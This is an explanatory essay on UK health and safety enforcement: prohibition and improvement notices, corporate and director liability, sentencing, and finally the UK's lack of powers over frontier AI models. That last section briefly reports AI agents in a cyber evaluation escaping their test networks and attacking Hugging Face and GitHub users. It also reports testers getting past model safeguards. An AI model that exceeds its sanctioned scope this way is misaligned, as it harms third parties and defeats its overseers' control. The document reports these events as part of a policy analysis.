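An inspector serving an immediate prohibition notice has to decide quickly and may be wrong. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court settled what happens when the company can later prove the mistake.

In April 2013, an HSE inspector and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. They examined the stairways and walkways to the helideck, which was the main way on and off the installation, and thought corrosion had weakened the metal so badly that someone could fall through. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a fire axe. The lead inspector served a prohibition notice.

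Chevron appealed in May, and in July it had the suspect metalwork taken off the installation and tested. According to the expert report, all of it passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the inspector had hit with the axe. The damage made it impossible to tell whether that panel would otherwise have passed.

The tribunal would have upheld the notice, with some changes, on the information that the inspector had or should have had. After also considering the test results, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice. In a 2015 case, the Court of Appeal in England had held that tribunals should consider only what the inspector knew or ought to have known. The Inner House, Scotland's highest civil court, disagreed and allowed Chevron's evidence, so the correct approach depended on where the company was.

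The inspector argued that the English rule protected his ability to act promptly, and that allowing new evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive. The argument has some merit. An inspector can be right to stop an activity on the information available, even if a laboratory later shows that it was safe, and it may seem unfair for a tribunal to cancel a notice that the inspector had a duty to serve.

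The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Chevron. Lady Black reasoned that the appeal is against the notice, whereas the inspector's argument treated it as an appeal against his opinion. The tribunal must decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and can use any relevant evidence, including evidence that emerged later.

She also relied on the lack of a procedure for withdrawing an immediate notice, which meant that even an inspector completely convinced by the test results could not withdraw one. If the tribunal had to ignore the results as well, the company would remain bound by a notice about a danger that never existed, and might have to carry out pointless repairs before it could restart the activity. The inspector replied that nobody would enforce such a notice in practice, but the court did not think a company should have to rely on that.

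Under the ruling, the tribunal still assesses the risk as it was on the day of the notice, so a company cannot get a notice cancelled by repairing the stairs afterwards. It also cannot ignore a notice that it expects to overturn, because breaching it before it is cancelled remains an offence.

Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, a briefing for Scottish lawyers, noted that notices had until then been hard to overturn even when a company could show there had been no risk. The decision helps companies that can afford expert testing. But I don't expect it to make inspectors much more timid, because the notice still stops the activity at once, and the UK Supreme Court suggested that inspectors might feel freer to serve one knowing that a tribunal can correct an error.

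The judgment also shows why companies appeal after the danger has passed. HSE keeps a public database of notices, and an entry can damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning contracts. According to the inspector's side, wanting to stay off the database is a very common motive for appealing. HSE waits for the outcome of an appeal before registering a notice, and never registers one that the company overturns. A yearly total taken from the database would therefore undercount the notices that inspectors serve.

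### West Coast Railways

On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train run by West Coast Railways passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire and stopped across a main-line junction. Nobody was hurt, because the train that the signal was protecting had already gone through. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which is independent of ORR, found that the crew had earlier overridden an automatic brake application and, in doing so, disabled the system that should have slowed the train before the red signal.

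Network Rail acted before ORR did. In early April it used its contract with the company to suspend the company's access to the track, which stopped all of its trains on the national network. Network Rail did not have to satisfy any of the statutory tests that bind ORR. It still took about four weeks to act, and the company could have had another accident in that time.

ORR began the process of revoking the company's safety certificate. In May it decided to serve an improvement notice instead, and Network Rail restored access the same month. Revocation might have been hard to justify by then, because the company had been changing its procedures to regain access and had a decent argument that it now met the conditions for a certificate. The threat of revocation may have encouraged those changes, but the company was already losing business every day because of Network Rail's ban, so it is hard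 to know how much difference the threat made.

The improvement notice did not solve the problem. In October, staff on another of the company's trains disabled the train protection system. The company's crews had now twice run a train without a system meant to stop it at a red signal. The notice could require better arrangements by a deadline, but inspectors couldn't be in every cab to check that crews followed them.

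In November, ORR banned the company from running steam trains on the main line. This suited the immediate danger much better than revocation, because it could take effect without 28 days for representations and did not affect the company's other trains. In February 2016, ORR prohibited the company from running any trains on the main line. While this lasted, it had much the same effect as losing the certificate. But a company under a prohibition notice can resume the activity once it has remedied the matters the notice lists, whereas a company that has lost its certificate must apply for another. West Coast Railways eventually returned to the network.

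The prosecution ended in June 2016 at Swindon Crown Court, after guilty pleas. The judge fined the company £200,000, ordered it to pay £64,000 in costs, and gave the driver a four-month suspended prison sentence. This was fifteen months after the train passed the signal, so the prosecution did not keep the company's trains off the track in the meantime. It punished the company and the driver for the March 2015 incident, which none of the notices could do.

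The company went from a complete ban to an improvement notice, then to a partial ban and another complete one. The steps didn't get steadily harsher because ORR was responding to what it kept finding. ORR didn't use its power to end the company's permission for good.

### Notices at Hartlepool

Recent notices at EDF's Hartlepool nuclear power station concerned much more ordinary hazards than a reactor accident. In February 2025, a scaffolder working in the reactor hall suffered a minor neck burn from a defective light fitting. EDF had found the defect the previous October but had not assessed the danger correctly, according to ONR (2025), which served an improvement notice. EDF got a short extension in July because it had made progress (ONR, *Improvement notice extended*, 2025), and it had complied by August (ONR, *EDF complies with improvement notice*, 2025).

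In November 2025, two EDF technicians at the same station disconnected a joint on a system containing pressurised hydraulic oil, and the oil came into contact with them. Both went to hospital as a precaution. ONR (2026) found that EDF had not given them the information they needed to do the work safely. In January it served another improvement notice, with a deadline of 17 April.

ONR served this notice under licence condition 28, which governs the examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of plant. The notice depended on the Energy Act, because the 1974 Act alone does not let an inspector serve an improvement notice for breach of a licence condition. There had been no risk to nuclear safety, and ONR did not need to find one or to criticise the station's safety case. A month later, ONR (2026) used general health and safety law to serve a notice about portable electrical equipment at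 Hunterston B, another EDF site, although nobody had been hurt there.

EDF again missed the original deadline at Hartlepool. ONR's *Short extension to Hartlepool improvement notice* (2026) gave the company more time, as before, because it had made progress. ONR is probably right to prefer a proper repair a few weeks late to a hurried one on time if the remaining risk is small, even though extensions like these could make the deadlines look negotiable.

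The larger difficulty is that a notice covers only the breach the inspector has identified. EDF complied with the notice about assessing defects in August 2025, and three months later two of its workers had a different kind of accident. In March 2026, ONR moved Hartlepool to "significantly enhanced regulatory attention" (*Hartlepool Nuclear Power plant comes under special measures*, Wilkinson and Kumar, 2026). ONR said that the station was safe to keep running and that the change was meant to improve its performance on conventional health and safety. The change addresses the site as a whole, which is difficult to do through individual notices.

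## Criminal liability of companies and their directors

The notices at Hartlepool made EDF fix the faults that inspectors had found, but only a criminal court can punish a company for letting such faults develop. For most health and safety offences, a court in England and Wales can fine a company any amount and send an individual to prison for up to two years. The regulator there normally brings the prosecution itself.

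### Four offences

Suppose the operator of the imaginary gas platform has exposed its contractors to the risk of an explosion, skipped a risk assessment that regulations require, kept producing after the regulator suspended its safety case, and ignored a prohibition notice. It has committed four offences, and the prosecutor must prove something different for each.

| Offence | Where the law creates it | What the prosecutor must prove |
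|---|---|---|
| Breach of a general duty | 1974 Act, s. 33(1)(a) | The company exposed people to a real risk |
| Breach of a specific regulation | 1974 Act, s. 33(1)(c) | The company did not do what the regulation requires |
| Operating without permission | Offshore and rail: s. 33(1)(c). Nuclear: the 1965 Act | The company operated with no valid permission |
| Defying a notice | 1974 Act, s. 33(1)(g) | The notice was in force and the company disobeyed it |

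Breach of a general duty is by far the widest offence, because nearly every employer owes the duties in sections 2 and 3. Operating without permission is the narrowest, because it is an offence only where the law requires permission. Offshore, regulations 25 and 26 forbid a duty holder to operate during a suspension or prohibition, so doing so is an ordinary breach of regulations.

Section 33 of the 1974 Act also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement when supplying information that safety law requires or when trying to obtain a document under it. A company that knowingly understated the chance of an explosion in its safety case could therefore be prosecuted even if the platform never leaked.

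### Why nobody has to be hurt

In 2006, a nine-year-old boy reached through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the other side. The gate opened and crushed him. EGS, a small company, had installed the components that made the gate work electronically. The trial judge stopped the general duty charge against EGS because he thought the prosecution had not connected the company's conduct with the accident or shown that the risk was foreseeable.

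The Court of Appeal held in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) that the prosecution did not have to prove that the company caused an accident, or that a reasonable company would have noticed the danger, because the offence under section 3 is exposing people to a risk. The risk only has to be more than trivial or fanciful. The court was applying *R v Chargot*, a 2008 House of Lords decision that treated sections 2 and 3 as describing a result the employer must achieve.

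The Court of Appeal had already applied this principle in 1993, when it upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella bacteria in the museum's cooling towers, although there was no proof that any passer-by had breathed them in.

Once the prosecutor has proved the exposure beyond reasonable doubt, section 40 requires the accused company to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The company only has to show that this is more likely than not, but the company loses if the jury cannot decide either way.

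Putting the burden of proof on the defendant is unusual in criminal law, and in 1975 an MP asked the government to return it to the prosecution. Hansard records that the minister refused on the grounds that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty. Courts later disagreed about the section until a 2002 Court of Appeal decision, *Davies v HSE*, appeared to settle the matter, according to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof* by the law firm CMS.

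The minister's reason is particularly good when the company has a safety case. The company should already have written down why any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth, and if the reasoning is sound, much of its defence is ready. But if the safety case shows that the company rejected an extra gas detector on cost without estimating the benefit, the prosecutor can use the document as evidence against it.

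A prosecution is still much easier after an accident. Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that when someone is injured at work, the facts will speak for themselves. When nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor has to identify the particular risk and prove how the company fell short. This is manageable for a missing guardrail but much harder for a badly designed shutdown system that has never had to work, because the trial could become a dispute between experts over a very small probability.

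### When the safety case becomes enforceable

A breach of regulation 28 of the 2015 offshore regulations is easier to prove. The regulation requires compliance with any procedure or arrangement in the current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. This duty does not include the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", so section 40 does not apply. The prosecutor needs to prove only that the accepted case described such a procedure and that people on the platform did not follow it.

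The contractors who welded beside the gas pipework with the detectors off did something the safety case forbade, so the operator has breached regulation 28. Nobody has to calculate the chance of an explosion to establish the breach. The operator has two possible defences, and must prove whichever one it relies on.

The first defence applies when following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of safety and there was too little time to revise the case. This would cover a manager who departed from the evacuation plan because the planned route was on fire, but it would not help the welders' employer or the operator.

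The second defence applies only if the offence was due to another person's breach of the separate duty to co-operate offshore, and the operator took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. It might succeed if the operator had trained the contractors, checked their work and locked the detector controls, but probably not if the operator knew the fumes kept triggering the detectors and left the contractors to deal with it.

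Regulation 40 sets the maximum penalties for breaching any of these regulations:

| Court | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Magistrates' court, England and Wales | Three months in prison, a fine, or both |
| Lower-level (summary) trial, Scotland | Twelve months in prison, a fine up to the statutory maximum, or both |
| Trial on indictment, for more serious cases | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |

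Regulation 28 gives companies a reason to write vaguely. If a company promises to test the detectors every week, it commits an offence whenever someone misses a week, while a promise to test them "regularly" is much harder to break. Offshore, the regulator can counter this by refusing to accept a vague safety case. If companies had to follow their own documents but nobody could reject those documents, companies could lower their risk of prosecution by promising less.

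Nuclear security law works similarly. In October 2024, Westminster Magistrates' Court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs the nuclear site in Cumbria, £332,500 plus about £53,000 in costs. The company had pleaded guilty to three offences under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 for failing to meet the standards in its approved cyber security plan between 2019 and 2023. ONR, which prosecuted, had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The prosecution shows that a court will punish a company for departing from an approved document before any harm results, although the document here was a security plan rather than a safety case.

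### Directors and managers

A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders ultimately bear the cost of any fine. Section 37 of the 1974 Act therefore provides that directors, managers, secretaries and similar officers can also be convicted of the company's offence. The prosecutor must prove that the company committed the offence, and that it did so with the officer's consent or connivance or that the offence was attributable to the officer's neglect.

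Under HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, consent and connivance both mean that the person knew the facts and made a decision based on them. Neglect can include facts that the person ought to have known but did not. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* notes that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they never hear about problems.

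Whether section 37 covers someone depends little on their job title. In *R v Boal*, a case about a similar provision in fire safety law, an appeal court set aside a bookshop manager's convictions because he only ran the premises from day to day and did not decide company policy. In *Armour v Skeen*, a Scottish court held that section 37 covered a council's director of roads. He was not a "director" in the company law sense, but the council had told him to write a safety policy for his department and he had not done it.

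On the gas platform, the supervisor who switched off the detectors would probably fall outside section 37, but he could be guilty of breaching the separate duty that section 7 places on employees. The operations director might fall within section 37 if she had read three reports about disabled detectors and done nothing. Even if only she were on trial, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the operator had committed an offence.

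A court can also disqualify a convicted director from running companies, which could be worse than a fine for a senior executive. A magistrates' court can impose a ban of up to five years, and the Crown Court up to 15.

Prosecutions of individuals seem to be rare in the rail industry. ORR lists twelve convictions from its health and safety prosecutions between 2023 and 2025, and every defendant is an organisation. A court sentenced a driver alongside West Coast Railways in 2016, but he was not a director. One possible reason is that knowledge in a large company is spread across many people, so prosecutors may not be confident of proving that any single director knew enough, or neglected enough, to be convicted.

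### Corporate manslaughter

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 created a separate and much more serious crime, corporate manslaughter (called corporate homicide in Scotland). For an organisation to be guilty, the way it managed or organised its activities must have caused someone's death and been a gross breach of a duty of care it owed that person. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management must also have played a substantial part in the breach.

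A prosecutor does not have to prove any of these under section 3 of the 1974 Act. Causation alone would have been a serious obstacle in a case like *EGS*. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to the prosecution, so a safety regulator cannot bring one on its own authority.

Only an organisation can commit the offence. The 2007 Act bars the prosecution of individuals for helping or encouraging it, although a director whose own gross negligence killed somebody could still be charged with ordinary manslaughter. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and the court can also order the organisation to publicise its conviction. Under the sentencing guideline for England and Wales, the starting point for a large company's fine is £7.5 million in the more serious of the two categories of offence.

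Prosecutors can bring a manslaughter charge only after a fatal accident, which is what a safety case is supposed to prevent. The offences under the 1974 Act matter more here because a regulator can prosecute them before anyone has died.

### How a court works out the fine

The Sentencing Council's guideline on health and safety offences, which covers England and Wales, came into force in February 2016 and applied when the court sentenced First Greater Western in October 2025. The judge first assesses culpability, from low to very high, and then the harm that the offence risked, based on how bad the injury could have been and how likely it was. A risk of death falls into category 1 if death was highly likely, category 2 if the likelihood was medium, and category 3 if it was low.

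Suppose an English court convicts the platform's operator of exposing the contractors to an explosion. The operator's turnover is £200 million, and the guideline treats any company with a turnover of at least £50 million as large. The judge finds high culpability, because managers had ignored repeated warnings about the detectors, and a medium likelihood of death. The starting point for the fine is therefore £1.1 million, within a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million.

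No accident happened, but an explosion could have killed everyone on board, so the judge must consider moving up a harm category or well up the range. If this takes the fine to £2.1 million, a clean record and prompt repairs might bring it down to £1.8 million. The judge then checks it against the company's finances, because the fine has to be large enough to matter to managers and shareholders. Finally, a guilty plea at the first opportunity takes off a third, leaving the operator to pay £1.2 million.

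ORR publishes the culpability and harm findings for many of its cases, so some fines can be compared with the guideline. All five companies below pleaded guilty.

| Company and year of sentence | Culpability and harm category | Guideline starting point (range) for a large company | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amey Rail, 2023 | Medium, 2 | £600,000 (£300,000 to £1.5m) | £533,334 |
| First Greater Western, 2025 | Medium, 2 | £600,000 (£300,000 to £1.5m) | £1m |
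| Siemens, 2023 | Medium, 2 | £600,000 (£300,000 to £1.5m) | £1.4m |
| Network Rail (Margam), 2025 | High, 1 | £2.4m (£1.5m to £6m) | £3.75m |
| Transport for London, 2023 | High, 1 | £2.4m (£1.5m to £6m) | £10m |

Amey's fine is almost exactly £800,000 less a third for its guilty plea. If First Greater Western received the same reduction, its fine was £1.5 million before the reduction, the top of the range. If the reduction was only a quarter, the starting figure was about £1.33 million. The two companies' fines probably differ because of their size. ORR describes Amey as large and First Greater Western as very large, and the guideline lets a judge go outside the range when a company's turnover is far above £50 million. Transport for London, also very large, received a fine well above the range after the Croydon tram crash, which killed seven people. The guideline sets no fixed ceiling,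 unlike the EU's AI Act, which caps fines by turnover or a fixed sum.

### The death near Twerton

First Greater Western, which trades as Great Western Railway (GWR), runs trains between London and the west of England. On 1 December 2018, 28-year-old Bethan Roper put her head out of a window on one of its trains near Twerton, outside Bath, and a tree branch struck and killed her. The train had "droplight" windows, which passengers could lower to reach the outside door handle.

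GWR had good reason to know about the danger. In August 2016 a signal gantry had killed a passenger leaning out of a similar window on a Gatwick Express train near Balham. According to ORR, GWR did not write a risk assessment for these windows until September 2017. That assessment rated them among GWR's most significant risks to passengers, but GWR had still not carried out some of the precautions it had planned when Ms Roper died.

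GWR pleaded guilty to breaching its general duty under section 3 and to breaching regulation 19 of the 2006 rail safety regulations, which requires a risk assessment. The same failure can therefore amount to two of the four offences. As well as the £1 million fine, GWR had to pay about £78,000 in costs. The BBC's *Rail firm fined £1m over train passenger's death* quoted the chief inspector of railways, Richard Hines, as saying that train operators should "act swiftly when safety recommendations are made".

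In July 2019, a court fined Govia Thameslink Railway, which ran the Gatwick Express, £1 million over the Balham death (ORR, 2020). Ms Roper had died seven months earlier, so GWR could not have learned from the sentence in time to help her, though it could have learned from the Balham accident itself and any investigation report.

### Recent cases offshore and at Hinkley Point C

Offshore prosecutions can be even slower. In September 2014 Sean Anderson fell through an open grating on BP's Unity platform in the North Sea and died. BP pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and Aberdeen Sheriff Court fined it £650,000 in 2024. The platform had a safety case, but falling through an open grating is an ordinary workplace hazard that can be identified without one.

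An older case is closer to what offshore safety cases are for. In March 2012 a well on Total's Elgin platform began leaking gas, and it took more than seven weeks to stop. The gas did not ignite and everyone on the platform got off safely, but Total was still punished for the danger. It pleaded guilty to breaching the regulations on offshore wells, and in December 2015 the same court fined it £1.125 million.

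The prosecutions over a death at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, have no outcome yet. Jason Waring, a 48-year-old site supervisor, died there in November 2022. ONR charged three companies: NNB Generation Company, which is building the station, and the contractors Bouygues Travaux Publics and Laing O'Rourke Delivery. It charged NNB with failing to plan, manage, monitor and co-ordinate the construction work safely, according to ONR's *First court hearing for Hinkley Point C fatality prosecution* (2025). All three companies have pleaded not guilty, according to ONR's *Companies deny offences in relation to nuclear construction site fatality* (2025). The trial should begin at Bristol Crown Court on 17 January 2028 and last four to six weeks, according to ONR's *Trial date set for Hinkley Point C fatality prosecution* (2026).

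The two contractors also face a separate trial over an incident involving a wall of steel reinforcing mesh at the same site. According to ONR's *New charges added in rebar mesh wall incident at Hinkley Point C* (2026), they denied the original charges, and prosecutors have since added two more, bringing the total to four.

Both sets of charges concern construction safety. The station has no working reactor, and the prosecutor does not need to show that anything was wrong with its nuclear safety case.

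### Does acceptance protect the company?

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express head-on, killing 31 people. The Thames Trains driver had qualified only 13 days earlier. The signal's position made it hard to see, and other drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years.

Thames Trains pleaded guilty to offences under the 1974 Act over its driver training and was fined £2 million in 2004. Network Rail, which had taken over the track company Railtrack, pleaded guilty over the failure to deal with the signal and was fined £4 million in 2007.

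Regulations made in 1994 had required both companies to have an accepted safety case. Each safety case covered the company's operations as a whole, so Thames Trains had to describe how it managed the risks of running trains, and Railtrack how it managed the risks of its track and signals. Their offences, which concerned driver training and badly placed signals, fell within those subjects.

Under the 1994 system, HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, but Railtrack accepted those of the train operators that used its track. So only the Network Rail conviction shows that a regulator's acceptance gave no immunity. Regulations made after the crash made HSE responsible for accepting the train operators' cases as well.

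Both companies pleaded guilty, so neither court had to decide how much an accepted safety case helps as a defence. The wording of the 1974 Act suggests that it helps a little. Section 33 makes no exception for a company with an accepted case, but under section 40 the company could point out that HSE's specialists had read its reasoning and had not asked for more. A jury might find that persuasive if the safety case had described the danger, but much less so if the company had failed to follow its own procedures.

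Acceptance of a safety case should not protect the company from prosecution, because the company could then stop looking for hazards once the regulator had signed off the document. The regulator has much less at stake if it makes a mistake, since under regulation 36 of the 2015 offshore regulations its failure to carry out a duty in those regulations is not an offence.

### The objection that prosecution discourages candour

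A company that fears prosecution may stop recording safety concerns. The GWR case seems to show why. The company's own assessment identified the windows as a serious danger, and the prosecution could use it to show that the company knew of the danger and had not acted. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is better off not carrying out such an assessment.

The two window cases suggest that this would be bad advice. Govia Thameslink had not assessed the risk at all, while GWR assessed it late and then failed to do everything it had planned. Both paid £1 million, so the company with no assessment gained no obvious advantage, though two cases cannot prove much, especially when the companies' finances and the judges' reasoning may have differed. The law is designed to prevent such an advantage. Failing to assess a risk is often an offence in itself, and a company with no record of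 its reasoning will struggle to prove under section 40 that it did everything reasonably practicable.

The objection is stronger for individuals. A technician who admits bypassing a detector gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but may also give an inspector evidence against the technician, a manager or the company. HSE accepts part of this. Its guidance warns that poorly judged prosecutions could make directors and senior managers refuse to take explicit responsibility for safety. HSE therefore does not automatically prosecute individuals when a company commits an offence. Inspectors should consider whether the person had real control over the matter, failed to take obvious steps or had ignored earlier warnings.

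ONR tries to make concealment more dangerous for a company than honesty, and it normally expects to prosecute a company that has deceived it about a significant risk. The offshore regulations also require duty holders to notify the regulator without delay of any immediate risk of a major accident, and to tell workers how to report concerns confidentially.

The law also gives witnesses some protection. Under section 20 of the 1974 Act, an inspector can compel a person to answer questions, but a prosecutor cannot use the answers against that person. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch investigates accidents without assigning blame, and keeps witness statements confidential unless a court orders their release. These protections make it safer to talk after an accident, but they give little reassurance to an engineer deciding whether to record a doubt in a safety case beforehand. Her employer's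 safety case has no such protection, and she may not want to supply the prosecution's strongest evidence.

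## What UK authorities can do about a frontier AI model

None of the permissions described so far applies to a frontier AI model. A company can train one in Britain, or offer one to people there, without first satisfying any regulator that it is safe. A government body tests these models, often before their release, but it has no power to stop a company from training or offering one.

### The AI Security Institute

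The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2025. It is a group of researchers and officials inside government. No Act of Parliament created it or gives it powers, so a company can refuse when AISI asks for a model.

Most of the big Western AI companies now agree to give AISI access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it early access under voluntary agreements, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that no other country outside the US could examine almost every frontier model from those companies. In 2024 a parliamentary committee had raised concerns about suggestions that AISI could not access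 some developers' models, according to the committee's summary on WiredGov.

AISI's access to frontier models also depends on the US government, whereas an offshore inspector's access to a platform does not depend on another government. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from frontier models for a time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October 2026, AISI was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

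When a model does badly in a test, AISI can tell the developer, help it fix the problem, brief ministers and regulators, and publish its findings. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI carried out "onerous testing of frontier models against clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a developer whose model crosses one of these lines has not broken any law, and may still release it. Developers probably act on much of what AISI tells them, since they would rather hear about a flaw before release than after.

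A tester can also lose control of a test. In an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, some AI agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest another company's models. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. Afterwards, AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove what an agent had left behind and notify the affected users, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also tightened its rules on internet access and added live monitoring. AISI could make these changes on its own authority because it ran the test, but it could only advise a developer whose test failed in the same way.

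### Why the minister saw no need for new powers

Narayan explained the government's position on 25 February 2026 in oral evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which UK regulators could block the deployment of an AI system that posed serious risks. He cited the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decision-making, and said that most other regimes check compliance after release. Those conditions govern how an organisation uses a system to make decisions about people, and don't cover what a model could do to a computer network.

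Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. She pointed out that, according to AISI's December 2025 report, testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Narayan replied that AISI had better access to unreleased models than anyone else, and that he saw no reason to think a different institutional design would improve its access or capabilities. He promised to keep the matter under review.

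*How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reported on 3 March that the minister's other reason for thinking AISI needed no additional statutory powers was that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

The first reason is a fair answer to a question about access, but it doesn't cover what happens after AISI finds something alarming. The government's record on the second is mixed. Ministers noticed that some chatbots might fall outside online safety law, and by May 2026 they had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring them in, according to a Commons answer published by Westminster Brief. That was quick by parliamentary standards, but legislation on frontier models has taken much longer.

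### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not announce a bill.

By September 2024 the government was drafting AI legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cites press reports that the legislation would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Sixteen companies had made these commitments at a summit in Seoul that year, agreeing among other things to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them.

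Making the commitments binding would have had a similar effect to regulation 28 offshore. Like that regulation, it would have tempted companies to promise less unless somebody could reject vague commitments.

The bill was then delayed. In evidence published on the UK Parliament website, a witness told a parliamentary inquiry of rumours that the consultation had moved to the following year, and complained that a law for "tomorrow's models, not today's" would miss systems already in use. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied, in *AI Security Institute*, that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators. But the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body, according to *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI.

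In July 2026 Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet. That month, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it seemed the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Onwurah asked him on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

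The government's 7 September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a proposed ban but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee found regulators could not test AI systems before release or block the release of one that posed unacceptable risks. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

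Ministers rejected a "kill switch", a means of turning off a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Mondaq thought the switch could work only with international agreement.

Narayan went a little further in a speech on 12 October, saying the government would legislate "wherever necessary" and would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as replying that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services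 that an AI system attacked.

The most detailed proposal came from MPs on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said AISI "is not a regulator" and listed ten gaps in UK law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The new regulator would be able to pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

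These powers would be close to the offshore regulator's power under regulation 26 to prohibit operation. They would match regulation 17 only if the bill also banned deployment until the regulator had accepted the developer's case. Without that ban, deployment would go ahead unless the regulator objected, as offshore drilling does.

ControlAI proposes something much more like a nuclear site licence. AISI would become a regulator, and a developer would need a licence to train any model with more than a set amount of computation. Nobody could develop or deploy certain systems without a robust safety case about the capabilities of concern.

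ControlAI also drafted the ban that ministers declined to support, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced it as a private member's bill in September. The bill would make it a crime to develop an AI system that can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or evading the government, police, armed forces or intelligence services. The maximum penalties would be life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company charged with doing this intentionally could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its own voluntary commitments on risk, so a voluntary safety case would not be a defence. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

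### Should the government have waited?

The government's main argument is that AI has too many uses for one regulator to understand them all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said sector regulators should therefore deal with the vast majority of systems at the point of use. This makes sense for a tool that helps doctors read scans, because a health regulator will know more about the patients than an AI specialist. Narayan also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that ministers regulate better when they can identify a specific harm.

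The Tony Blair Institute also worried that companies, which share models with AISI because they trust it as an independent technical body, might become less open if it could punish them. Most frontier developers are abroad, so Britain would find it hard to replace their voluntary cooperation with legal orders.

Critics reply that waiting has left the UK with "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", as a peer put it in a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought ministers already knew enough to legislate and that well-designed regulation need not hinder innovation.

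The point-of-use approach does not easily cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was testing the agents, and no hospital, bank or other customer was using them, so there was no sector regulator to turn to. A regulator that acts only once a product reaches its industry will be too late to deal with any danger that arises during training or testing.

The concern about trust is a good reason not to turn AISI into a regulator, but it does little to justify having no regulator at all. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would keep AISI as the source of technical evidence and give the regulatory powers to another body. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body's assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

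It is unclear how much a British regulator could achieve against a company in California. Its main threat would be to bar the company from the UK market, and the company might respond by releasing its model elsewhere first. Still, OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules with independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article also points out that rich companies can afford expensive compliance better than their smaller rivals.

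### Section 3 of the 1974 Act

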